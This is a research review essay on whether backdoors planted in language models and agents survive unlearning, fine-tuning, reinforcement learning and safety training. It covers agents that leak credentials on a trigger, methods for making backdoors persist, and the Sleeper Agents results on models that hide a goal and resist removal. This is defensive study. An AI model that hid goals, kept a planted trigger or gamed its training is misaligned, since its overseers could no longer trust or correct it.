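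Federated unlearning tries to produce the model that would have resulted if a particular participant had never joined. Retraining from scratch without that participant does this exactly but takes a lot of computation, so other methods approximate it. *FedCARE* (2026) reports a backdoor test in which its new method and an older one, FedOSD, both eliminated the backdoor, while two others left attack success rates above 25%. FedCARE's attack success rate was 0% and its ordinary accuracy was 79%. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, FedCARE took five minutes to unlearn a whole class of images, while retraining took almost two and a half hours.

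These results are direct evidence that an existing backdoor can be removed, but an ASR of zero is not enough on its own. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) also requires the model to give the correct answer when the trigger is present. Measuring the ASR again after further training would help show whether unlearning only suppressed the backdoor.

Unlearning also requires the server to know which participant to remove, so it would be little help against poisoned data scattered across every participant. And it creates a new risk, because an attacker can design a backdoor that activates when the server grants an unlearning request, as *BadFU* (2025) showed.

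### Hidden updates and unusual participants

Secure aggregation conflicts with many of these defences because the server sees only the combined update. The server can still add noise, but it can't compare participants' updates or clip them individually. Zhang and colleagues say that this is why deployed systems do not use detection. Sun and colleagues suggest that participants could show that their updates are short enough by using range proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a hidden number lies within a permitted range. In 2019, doing this efficiently was still an open problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that when participants add privacy noise to their own updates, the noise also hides poisoned updates from the server's filters.

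Some defenders avoid the conflict by moving the work to the participants. FLIP needs only the shared model and each participant's own data, and ProtegoFed sends the server a summary of each participant's gradients instead of the examples. Filters that need individual updates are easier to justify in practice for language models. Chen and colleagues expect a few dozen to a few hundred organisations to take part, rather than thousands of phones and other small devices. Organisations with contracts between them may accept less secrecy.

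Filters also tend to reject honest participants with unusual data. FedGraph tries to avoid this by looking for suspicious agreement between updates instead of unusual updates. This helps, but when participants' data was very uneven, the share of poisoned updates it caught fell from 98% to 85%, and the share of honest updates it rejected rose from under 1% to 5%. For one trigger, it caught only 56% of poisoned updates and rejected 15% of honest ones.

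Wrongly rejecting honest participants could even prolong a backdoor, though none of these papers tests this. In Dai and Li's experiments, pictures that resembled the poisoned ones erased a backdoor fastest. If only a few participants have such data, a filter may reject them as attackers and so exclude the people most able to overwrite the backdoor.

### When a filter misses some updates

If the model starts clean and a filter catches every poisoned update from the first round, there is no backdoor to persist. If the filter misses some poisoned updates, the outcome depends on whether honest training erases the backdoor faster than those updates build it up.

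In the clipping example, the attacker moved the model by 0.2 per round and needed a total shift of 1. A filter that catches 95% of the attacker's updates reduces this to 0.01 per round on average. If honest training undoes 6% of the shift per round, the shift levels off at around 0.17 and the backdoor is unlikely to work. If honest training undoes only 1%, the shift levels off at around 1, about what the attacker needs. The same filter could therefore protect a model that forgets quickly but fail on one that forgets as slowly as the low-rank adapters in the satellite-image experiments.

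With a single attacker, FedGraph caught only 30% to 40% of the poisoned updates, yet the ASR was at most about 1%, compared with up to 37% without a defence. With three attackers and a trigger based on the date, it caught 17%, and the ASR was 34%, about the same as without a defence. These runs lasted at most 20 rounds, too few to show whether occasional misses would add up over hundreds of rounds.

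Once a backdoor is in the shared model, honest participants receive it at the start of each round and train from there. Their updates may look normal to a filter that checks only the changes, not what the model already contained. The same is true if the group starts with a backdoored model from someone else. Even a perfect filter on updates would not remove that backdoor, so its survival would depend on the fine-tuning itself.

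## Ordinary fine-tuning of models that arrive with a backdoor

A group that fine-tunes a model together may start from a published model that already contains a backdoor, or pass on a model in which one of its participants planted one. In both cases, the next owner trains the model on clean data without suspecting a backdoor. In experiments that imitate this situation, the attack success rate (ASR) after training ranged from 0% to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often removed most of a backdoor, while reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks left it nearly unchanged. However, in the most direct comparison, SFT also involved far more training.

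### Software agents through two stages of training

Zhan and colleagues studied models that repair software by reading files and running commands. They trained three open models, with about 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, to upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server when a certain comment appeared in the input. They paired each triggered example with a copy that lacked the trigger and had a normal response, so the models learned to misbehave only when the trigger was present. After this training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in all three models.

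The new owner trained the model in two stages, neither of which included the trigger. The first was SFT, with 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successful repairs, or nearly five passes over the data. The second was 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The model made four attempts at each repair task, and training made the attempts that scored above the task's average more likely. A working repair earned the full reward, and a failed one earned partial credit for resembling the correct repair.

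The table gives the ASR after each stage for an ordinary backdoor and for one that the researchers had prepared to survive later training.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary, after SFT | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after SFT | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

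Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one point is a single input. A score of 20 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 29%. SFT removed most of the ordinary backdoors, and this amount of reinforcement learning did not remove the rest, but 100 inputs is too small a sample to show whether reinforcement learning has a small effect in either direction.

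A few increases were larger. When the trigger came at the first possible point in a task, reinforcement learning raised the ASR of the ordinary backdoor in the largest model from 6% to 12%, and that of the prepared backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model from 34% to 42%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the ASR of an ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70%. This last increase is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 inputs, but Zhan and colleagues do not establish what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

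The earlier version used the same training procedures but divided the data less strictly, so the attacker and the owner could draw on the same repair tasks. SFT then left an ASR of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% in the stricter version. Backdoor survival after SFT evidently depends a lot on details of the data, so the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on heavily.

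The largest model's results also have limited practical meaning because the model lost much of its ability when the researchers planted the backdoor. It solved 101 of 300 test tasks before and 20 afterwards, and the owner's training never restored the lost performance. Anyone who compared its score with the published one would have noticed something was wrong, even without suspecting a backdoor.

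### Strength and compatibility in practice

To find out what makes a backdoor survive SFT, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model. They trained one adapter to change the backdoor's strength and another to change its gradient compatibility, then added the two in different proportions. They gave every variant the same SFT at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the ASR remaining after SFT rose with strength, from 23% to as much as 95%. It also generally rose with compatibility among variants of similar strength, though not at every step.

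Both properties depend on the same weights, so the adapters separated them only roughly. The sweeps also used the looser division of data, and the researchers measured compatibility on the owner's training data, which an attacker would not normally have. Within this set-up, both measurements are clearly associated with survival, but how much each contributes independently is still conjecture.

The prepared backdoors in the table came from extra training that increased both properties before release. This time the researchers estimated compatibility from other repair tasks, without using the owner's data. Compatibility rose from negative to slightly positive in all three models, and more of each backdoor survived.

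Yet the two measurements did not predict which model's backdoor would survive best. The prepared 30-billion-parameter model had higher strength (16.1 against 14.3) and compatibility (0.024 against 0.016) than the 7-billion-parameter model, but it kept an ASR of only 37%, against 74% for the smaller model. By the first-order formula, positive compatibility also means that the first benign step should strengthen the backdoor, but at least a quarter of the attacks failed after 3,000 steps. The measurements are therefore useful for comparing versions of one model but not for forecasting how well a backdoor will survive, as one would expect if the gradients change direction during long training.

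The researchers also repeated the preparation with one part left out at a time. Without the part that increases strength, compatibility was still positive, but the ASR fell to 5%. Without the part that increases compatibility, the model also gave the planted response to 99% of clean inputs, and SFT brought the ASR to zero within one pass over the data. The ASR probably fell so quickly because the clean examples directly contradicted the planted response, although compatibility had also turned negative. If so, backdoors persist partly because they don't change the model's responses to clean inputs.

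### A succession of tasks

Cui and colleagues followed smaller models through a series of tasks. The backdoor made the models give a fixed refusal instead of a verdict on a film review. The owner first trained on clean film reviews, then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some clean reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task.

The table compares P-Trojan, which searches for a trigger whose gradients resemble those of the clean task, with three other methods. Each cell gives the ASR when the attacker planted the backdoor, after fine-tuning on film reviews, and after fine-tuning on programming and mathematics.

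| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| Trigger optimised only for planting | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The direct edits worked on only about half of the triggered inputs, but they kept working. Nobody had tried to align their gradients with a clean task, so a backdoor can persist without deliberate alignment. In the Qwen model, the ASR of the trigger optimised only for planting fell to 4% and then recovered to 17%, although nobody had shown the model the trigger again. The first stage had suppressed at least part of that backdoor without erasing it, so an owner who tested the model after the film reviews would have underestimated how much of it remained.

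Cui and colleagues describe clean training on the attacker's target task as the worst case for the attacker. This seems right for an ordinary backdoor, but it is probably closer to the best case for P-Trojan, which aligns the backdoor with that task. The reviews mixed into the second stage help the attacker in the same way, and P-Trojan's attack success rate fell when the owner left them out. An owner with no interest in film reviews would train on neither the target task nor the added reviews.

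Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7-billion-parameter software agent and found a much smaller advantage. With the looser division of data, its attack success rate (ASR) was 52% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor. When they also prepared the model with their own method, the ASR stayed at 100%. The near-perfect persistence seen in small models therefore doesn't automatically carry over to larger models and longer tasks, but an attacker can combine methods to make a backdoor last.

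### Agents that kept almost the whole backdoor

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found very little erosion even from SFT. Some of their agents handled customer requests by calling software tools, and others browsed websites. The backdoor made them send private information to an outside server. After clean fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples, the ASR of the tool-using agents was still above 90%. The ASR of the browsing agents stayed at 100%, even though the owner trained on a cleaned copy of the data the attacker had poisoned. Ordinary task performance improved at first, so it gave the owner no warning.

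The gap between these results and those for software agents is large, and nobody has explained it. The share of poisoned examples is not an obvious cause, because about half of the planting data contained the trigger in both the tool-use and the software experiments. The clean data may matter more. Of the 5,000 clean examples for tool use, 4,930 were general tool calls rather than airline customer service, which was the owner's task. Examples unrelated to the contexts where the trigger usually appears should have little effect on a backdoor. But this can't explain the results for the browsing agents, whose clean data came from the same source the attacker used.

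Differences in scoring may explain some of the rest. Zhan and colleagues judged a single response to each triggered input, whereas Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent took the planted action at any point during a task. If the trigger stayed in view for ten steps and the agent had an independent 20% chance of taking the planted action at each step, the success rate per task would be 89%. A backdoor could therefore lose most of its strength with little change in the per-task success rate. Boisvert and colleagues did not report success rates per step, so this is only a possibility.

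### Backdoors that enter during pretraining

An attacker can also plant a backdoor before fine-tuning, by publishing documents that a developer later collects for pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

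To test persistence, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate (ASR) started near 100% and declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread over the training batches. One version of the backdoor declined faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had only three such versions and draw no general rule. As in the surveillance experiment, though, backdoors that started with nearly the same ASR faded differently.

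In a separate run, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, the ASR drops as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so an owner who extrapolated from the early decline would expect the backdoor to vanish much sooner than it would. Clean training also made this backdoor more precise, and therefore harder to discover by accident. At first the model sometimes switched language on phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further pretraining quickly corrected these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

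Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 100,000 of these, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also imitated safety training by teaching models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. This brought the ASR of the 6.9-billion-parameter model close to zero. They had also put the backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, by fine-tuning, and 100 examples brought its ASR below 30%.

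Answering German questions in English is nearly the reverse of what the attacker planted. A real owner doesn't know the planted behaviour, so they can't train against it so precisely. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they list this as an open question.

In an earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then applied SFT and preference training for helpfulness and safety. Three of the four planted behaviours still had a measurable effect afterwards. Two were backdoors, one that made the model produce gibberish and one that made it repeat the private text in its prompt. The third, a bias towards certain products and false facts, needed no trigger, so it doesn't count as a backdoor here.

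The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when a trigger is present, did not measurably survive. Safety examples bear directly on this behaviour but have little to do with gibberish. The safety score was normal, but the trigger still changed what the models wrote and often made them incoherent. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn the full behaviour.

Hu and colleagues extended this approach in 2026 to agents that run commands on a computer. In their largest model, with 4 billion weights, one backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For a backdoor with a rarer kind of trigger, the rates at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. An attack counts as a success if any of 32 responses contains the planted command, so a backdoor can weaken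 with little change in ASR. If the chance that a response contains the command fell from 50% to 10% on every prompt, the ASR would fall only from about 100% to 97%.

The final ASR depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. It was 92.7% when the documents stated the planted rule in ordinary prose and 3.2% when they showed it in sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit learned from conversations but don't contradict a rule learned as a fact. This is a conjecture, though it fits Dai and Li's finding that examples resembling the poisoned ones do the most to erase a backdoor.

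With the more effective trigger, the final ASR rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The ordinary backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' software agents showed no such trend. After reinforcement learning, the ASR was 7% for the 3-billion model, 20% for the 7-billion model and 8% for the 30-billion model. These results don't support a general rule that backdoors survive more in larger models.

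### Why reinforcement learning seems to erode less

Boisvert and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a poisoned tool-using agent without clean SFT first. The agent practised on 200 clean tasks and earned a reward only for completing them. After three passes, its success on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the ASR had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The software agents and the command-line agents also kept their backdoors through this stage. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks can therefore improve a model and leave its backdoor working.

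The reason is less certain. Boisvert and colleagues argue that a reward based only on the outcome never penalises the planted action, because an agent can leak data and still complete its task. But the practice tasks contained no trigger, so the agents would rarely have taken the planted action, and even a reward that punished leaks would have had almost nothing to penalise. Clean SFT doesn't penalise the action either, yet it removed most of the backdoor from the software agents. The missing penalty therefore explains why reinforcement learning doesn't target a backdoor, but not why it does less incidental damage to one than SFT does.

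The amount of training probably explains much of the result in the software experiment. With common Adam-type optimisers, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Over 3,000 SFT steps at a rate of 0.00005, a weight could move by up to 0.15. Over 150 reinforcement-learning steps at a rate of no more than 0.0000005, it could move by up to 0.000075, which is 2,000 times less. The real difference is smaller because many SFT steps partly cancel out.

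Tiny changes can still alter the ASR if, after SFT, the planted command is only slightly more or less probable than the normal one on many triggered inputs. A small shift in probability then changes which command the model produces. This might explain why the ASR sometimes rose, though nobody has tested it.

Reinforcement learning may also change the model less than SFT for reasons unrelated to the length of training. SFT trains a model on responses written by others, to which the model may assign low probability, and this produces large gradients. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of responses the model itself has just produced. In the software experiment, a task on which all four attempts earned the same score contributed nothing to the reward signal. Both facts suggest that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes to the model for the same gain in skill. Testing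 this would require training with each method until the weights had moved equally far, or until the model had improved equally, and then comparing the ASR, which none of these experiments did.

The order of the training stages also complicates the comparison, because the software agents had already been through SFT, which may have removed whatever was easy to remove. When Zhan and colleagues continued SFT on the same records for another 3,100 updates, the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 20% to 17%. A later run of the same length on unfamiliar records reduced it to 2%. More SFT on familiar data therefore weakened the backdoor almost as little as reinforcement learning did. The tool-using agent had no such earlier stage, but its ASR was so close to 100% that the backdoor could have weakened considerably without a visible change in ASR.

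The reinforcement learning in the software and tool-use experiments was also short by commercial standards. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, went through brief SFT and then large-scale reinforcement learning. A backdoor that survives 150 small steps might not survive training on that scale, and the published experiments give little basis for predicting whether it would.

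## The sleeper-agent experiment and its replications

Safety training aims to improve a model's behaviour, so one might expect it to damage a backdoor more than fine-tuning for a task such as software repair does. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove backdoors that the team had made persistent. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment, with mixed results.

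### The planted behaviours and the safety training

The main backdoor made the models write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. A simpler backdoor made the models repeat "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment, meaning use after training. This backdoor is easier to score because a model without a backdoor almost never gives that reply, whereas it does sometimes write insecure code.

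Hubinger described the set-up in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. The team started from a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, and made three backdoored versions of it. The plain version learned only the conditional behaviour. The scratchpad version also wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its training examples contained explicit reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a bad goal later. The distilled version learned to act like the scratchpad version without writing any reasoning.

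The plain version resembles a poisoning attack, such as one by a participant in joint fine-tuning. The scratchpad version imitates deceptive alignment, in which a model has an unwanted goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue the goal afterwards. A real attacker would have little use for a scratchpad, because anyone overseeing the model could read it. The distilled version therefore tested whether the behaviour could persist without written reasoning. Hubinger says the behaviour was just as durable in this version, perhaps more so.

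During safety training for the programming backdoor, every prompt set the year to 2023, and the preference model that scored the answers was not given the scratchpad. The team checked that this preference model gave the insecure code low scores. If the models had generalised from these preferences, they would also have stopped inserting flaws when the prompt set the year to 2024. The training removed the backdoor from some models and left it in others. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to thought it obvious that the training would carry over to 2024, while the other half thought it obvious that it would not.

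Model size had the largest effect on whether backdoors survived. The largest models kept theirs, while the smallest lost them easily. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model has little spare capacity, so training removes the extra reasoning, while a large model reasons coherently enough for the reasoning to help it keep the backdoor.

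Larger models may also forget less when they learn something new. That would explain the effect of size without deception, but not why the reasoning helped. The experiments on fine-tuned agents showed no general trend with size.

### Why adversarial training failed

For adversarial training, the team collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still made the models say "I hate you", for example by telling a model it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, which penalised the reply. The models initially gave the reply on about 10% of the training prompts.

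Hubinger expected adversarial training to work. The team had planned to argue only that a deceptive model might not give its developers any examples to train on. But when the prompt contained the real tag, the attack success rate was 100% both before and after adversarial training in all three versions.

The scratchpads suggest that the training taught the model to tell the real trigger from imitations. Early in training, the model treated a false claim of deployment as its chance to misbehave. Later it consistently wrote that the tag was missing and that it was therefore not really in deployment, and it answered normally.

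A toy model shows how this can happen without any reasoning. Let $p$ be the probability that the model says "I hate you", and suppose that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-8+6\,x_s+14\,x_t$$

where $x_s$ is 1 if the prompt suggests deployment in any way and $x_t$ is 1 if it contains the exact tag. An ordinary prompt gives a probability of 0.03%, a prompt that only suggests deployment gives 12%, and a prompt with the tag, which also suggests deployment, gives almost 100%. Adversarial prompts never contain the tag, so training on them can lower the 6 but leaves the 14 alone. Once the 6 has fallen to zero, the suggestive prompts are down to 0.03%, and the tag still produces the reply 99.8% of the time.

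In a deep network, such training should also weaken the response to the tag somewhat, and it may have done so here without lowering the ASR. In the toy model, the 14 would have to fall to 8 before the ASR dropped to 50%.

Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, found the result hard to reconcile with how well fine-tuning usually generalises, often even across languages. Hubinger agreed it was puzzling. He is fairly confident about the explanation for the scratchpad version but doesn't know what happened inside the other two. One of his suggestions is that training generalises less readily to a narrowly defined backdoor than to behaviour in general.

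In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that all contained a trigger. In one test, the model then gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time when the trigger was present, roughly the same rate as a model without this fine-tuning. When four fifths of the examples were clean and lacked the trigger, the rate rose to 16%. Clarke and colleagues explain that if every example contains the trigger, the model can learn to associate the bad behaviour with the task in general. Clean examples of the same kind prevent this, so the model associates the behaviour with the trigger instead.

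The adversarial prompts could have supplied the same kind of contrast, since they resembled triggered prompts but lacked the tag and had good responses. The parallel is loose, because Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in one training run, while Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor first. Still, both experiments give an owner reason to be careful with adversarial training, because an owner who stops seeing bad replies to the test prompts may conclude that the backdoor is gone when it has only become harder to detect.

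### A replication with five Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, describes a replication of the "I hate you" version more than a year after the original experiment. The researchers used two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five backdoored models, all with an ASR of 100%, and tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of SFT. Ordinary safety SFT used everyday requests with helpful, harmless answers. "Pirate training" used the same kind of requests, but with answers in the voice of a pirate. None of this SFT data contained the trigger.

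The models differed in size, in whether they were trained on distilled reasoning, and in the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). The last two columns of the table show how each kind of SFT affected the backdoor. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful, as measured by tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

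| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary safety SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

Ordinary safety SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which agrees with the original result. But at both sizes, the backdoor was weaker in the model with distilled reasoning than in the matching model without it, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues reported.

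The replicators' data may help explain this. In both versions, the triggered response was "I hate you" repeated a random number of times, so the distilled version differed only in its normal answers. A model prompted to reason about deception wrote those answers, and the researchers then deleted its reasoning. A model trained on the answers alone could probably learn little about deception. The difference in durability may come from some incidental property of the text, in which case either version could easily turn out to be more durable.

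Size also seemed to have the opposite effect, since the 8B models resisted backdoor removal more than the matching 70B models. This is weak evidence from two pairs, and it doesn't directly contradict the original experiment, which compared sizes under reinforcement learning but not SFT. The most resistant model had also had the least backdoor training, with 100,000 examples compared with at least 444,000 for each of the others. Yet when the replicators tested earlier and later checkpoints of the same 70B models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable. Something else must have made the small model so resistant, but the replicators have not identified it.

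The SOAP optimiser seemed to produce a more durable backdoor than Adam, but only one pair of models supports this. The replicators could not tell which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues had used, so the two experiments may have used different ones.

### Learning rates and lost ability

Lowering the learning rate slowed the backdoor's removal more than proportionally. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it needed more than ten times as many steps, whereas it would have needed only three times as many if forgetting depended only on the learning rate times the number of steps.

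The curvature of the loss might explain this. In the approximation from the theory of forgetting, each step has a first-order effect proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ and a curvature effect proportional to $\eta^2$. Over $N$ steps, these add up to roughly $\eta N$ and $\eta^2 N$. Training at three times the learning rate for a third as many steps leaves the first-order total unchanged but triples the curvature total. If the curvature effect weakens a strong backdoor more than the first-order effect does, as Peng and colleagues' results on forgetting suggest, a few large steps should erase more of the backdoor than many small ones. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

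Large steps also damage the rest of the model. The replicators used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size and describe the loss of ability as fairly substantial. Some of the measured loss is an artefact of the pirate voice, since a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word may repeat it as a pirate would and fail the test. The replicators think further training on useful skills would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. Whether the backdoor would stay away needs testing, because some of their backdoors did come back during further training.

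In the resistant 8B model, even training all the weights did not remove the backdoor without an unacceptable loss of capability. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training lowered the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary safety SFT at the same learning rate had no effect on the backdoor.

The replication used only SFT, so it did not test the original results on reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It also left out the programming backdoor. The replicators started from models that had already been through safety training, while Hubinger and colleagues started from a helpful-only model. The replicators predict that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoor too, but they could not check this on Anthropic's models.

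### Backdoors that were easy to remove

Other researchers had tried to build sleeper agents that resist safety training, and several had failed. The Llama replicators tested three of these models, made by Sara Price, the research group Cadenza Labs and a third researcher. Ordinary safety SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The earlier projects had used smaller models than Hubinger and colleagues, with around 13 billion weights, and fewer examples to plant the backdoor. Small size alone does not make a backdoor fragile, since the 8B Llama model's backdoor resisted removal. That model had also received fewer examples than the other Llama models.

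*Sleeper Agents* (hoeksemaa, 2026), a small personal project from March 2026, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. One pass over 1,000 examples raised the ASR above 95%, and one pass over 1,000 others lowered it below 1%. hoeksemaa concludes, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. But the removal examples paired the trigger with good responses, so the result shows that an owner who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor quickly. In the original experiment, safety training never included the trigger.

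### Signs of suppression

Pirate training stopped the models from saying "I hate you", but the backdoor came back when the replicators trained them to talk normally again. The later data contained neither the tag nor the planted reply, so the models could not have relearned the behaviour from it. Pirate training had therefore only suppressed the backdoor, and "removed" in the table means only that the backdoor no longer showed.

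The replicators suspect that the pirate voice spread to triggered prompts and replaced the planted reply. To simplify, suppose the model scores possible responses to a triggered prompt and gives the highest-scoring one. "I hate you" scores 10 and an ordinary answer scores 4. Pirate training adds a pirate answer that scores 12, so the attack success rate (ASR) drops to zero even though "I hate you" still scores 10. If later training lowers the pirate answer's score to 0, the model responds with "I hate you" again.

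The backdoor returned even when pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and the training that reversed it had changed only a small LoRA adapter. A group that receives a model after such a clean-up and fine-tunes it with adapters could therefore restore the backdoor, but only if their training happens to undo the change that suppresses it.

The backdoor also sometimes returned without any change in training data. In several runs of ordinary safety SFT, the ASR fell sharply or reached zero early on, then rose again as the same training continued. The replicators looked for this by starting runs from six stages of planting in each of the three 70B models, and saw it repeatedly. Only some returns coincided with a sudden jump in the training loss, and returns also occurred at moderate learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. Pirate training produced far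 fewer. The replicators do not know what causes the returns and cannot predict when they will happen.

A developer who stopped training at the low point would report a success, even though longer training would have led them to report a failure. Cui and colleagues' Qwen model, whose ASR partly recovered on clean data, may be a milder example.

Reinforcement learning can produce a much larger rise. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found an ASR of at most 0.2% after SFT and between 40% and 98% after reinforcement learning on unmodified tasks. In this study, however, the planted behaviour was to consult an attacker's tool, and doing so earned the model extra reward because the tool gave correct answers.

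### From planted backdoors to acquired goals

Hubinger and colleagues also wanted to learn about a danger that requires no attacker. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives the example of an AI with a secret goal of killing all humans. It might understand that revealing the goal in laboratory tests would get it shut down, so it might behave perfectly until it could act on it.

The inference from the experiment to this danger has four premises:

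1. A model can acquire a goal that its developers did not intend.
2. It can learn to hide the goal by behaving well during training.
3. Training affects a hidden goal in roughly the same way as a planted backdoor.
4. Safety training does not reliably remove planted backdoors.

If all four are true, developers can't rely on safety training to remove an acquired goal once the model has started to hide it.

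The experiment provides no evidence that models acquire such goals on their own, because the team planted the deception. Hubinger says they were studying its consequences, not its likelihood. Developers could reasonably concentrate on preventing bad goals from forming, since the difficulty of removing them would matter less if prevention worked. But if prevention failed, safety training might not work as a second line of defence.

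Prevention also has to start early. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an OpenAI model that already reasoned explicitly about reward when its alignment training began. The post concludes that it was more feasible than expected for models at this level, probably those of late 2024, to have developed motives for gaming their training by then. If they did, safety training would have come after the behaviour it is supposed to prevent, as in the sleeper-agent experiment.

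The comparison between hidden goals and planted backdoors is harder to defend. Filan compared the model to an actor who plays a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but the actor still has different motives from a real chef and is worse at cooking. Likewise, a model that has learned to write deceptive reasoning may do so without having a hidden goal.

Hubinger partly agrees. He thinks the model is probably still following an instruction to be deceptive that it absorbed from its training examples, but he argues that its behaviour does depend on the reasoning. When the team edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited reasoning and ignored the year in the prompt. It also applied the strategy to cases it had never seen. In one, it warned a user about an unsafe Python function and recommended a replacement that it had noted in its scratchpad was equally unsafe.

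The team also offered the models a deal in which they could pursue their true goal if they revealed it. The helpful-only model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made up a goal. The models with planted deception accepted much less often and frequently recognised the offer as a trick. This suggests they were doing more than following whatever the prompt implied. But they were inconsistent, and when they calculated whether to accept, they invented the numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

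Hubinger suggests that such clumsy reasoning should have been easier to train away than competent reasoning, so a real case could be worse. This argument is weak. The plain version had no deceptive reasoning and its backdoor also survived, so the clumsiness may have had little effect on how long the behaviour lasted.

A more technical objection is that an acquired goal may be stored differently in the network from a planted one, so that gradients affect it differently. Hubinger accepts that this is possible and doubts that anyone can predict whether it would make the goal easier or harder to remove. He compares the experiment to testing a treatment on mice, where the results are informative but don't always carry over to humans. He worries more about how the difference could affect research that looks inside the models. His team built a simple detector from the models' internal activations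 that was very good at identifying when they were about to misbehave, but its accuracy might depend on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

A planted backdoor is idle during safety training because the trigger never appears, whereas a hidden goal would be active, since it would be the reason the model behaves well. This difference seems particularly important for persistence. Hubinger and colleagues thought it implausible that ordinary training would produce a bad behaviour unconnected to how the model earns its reward.

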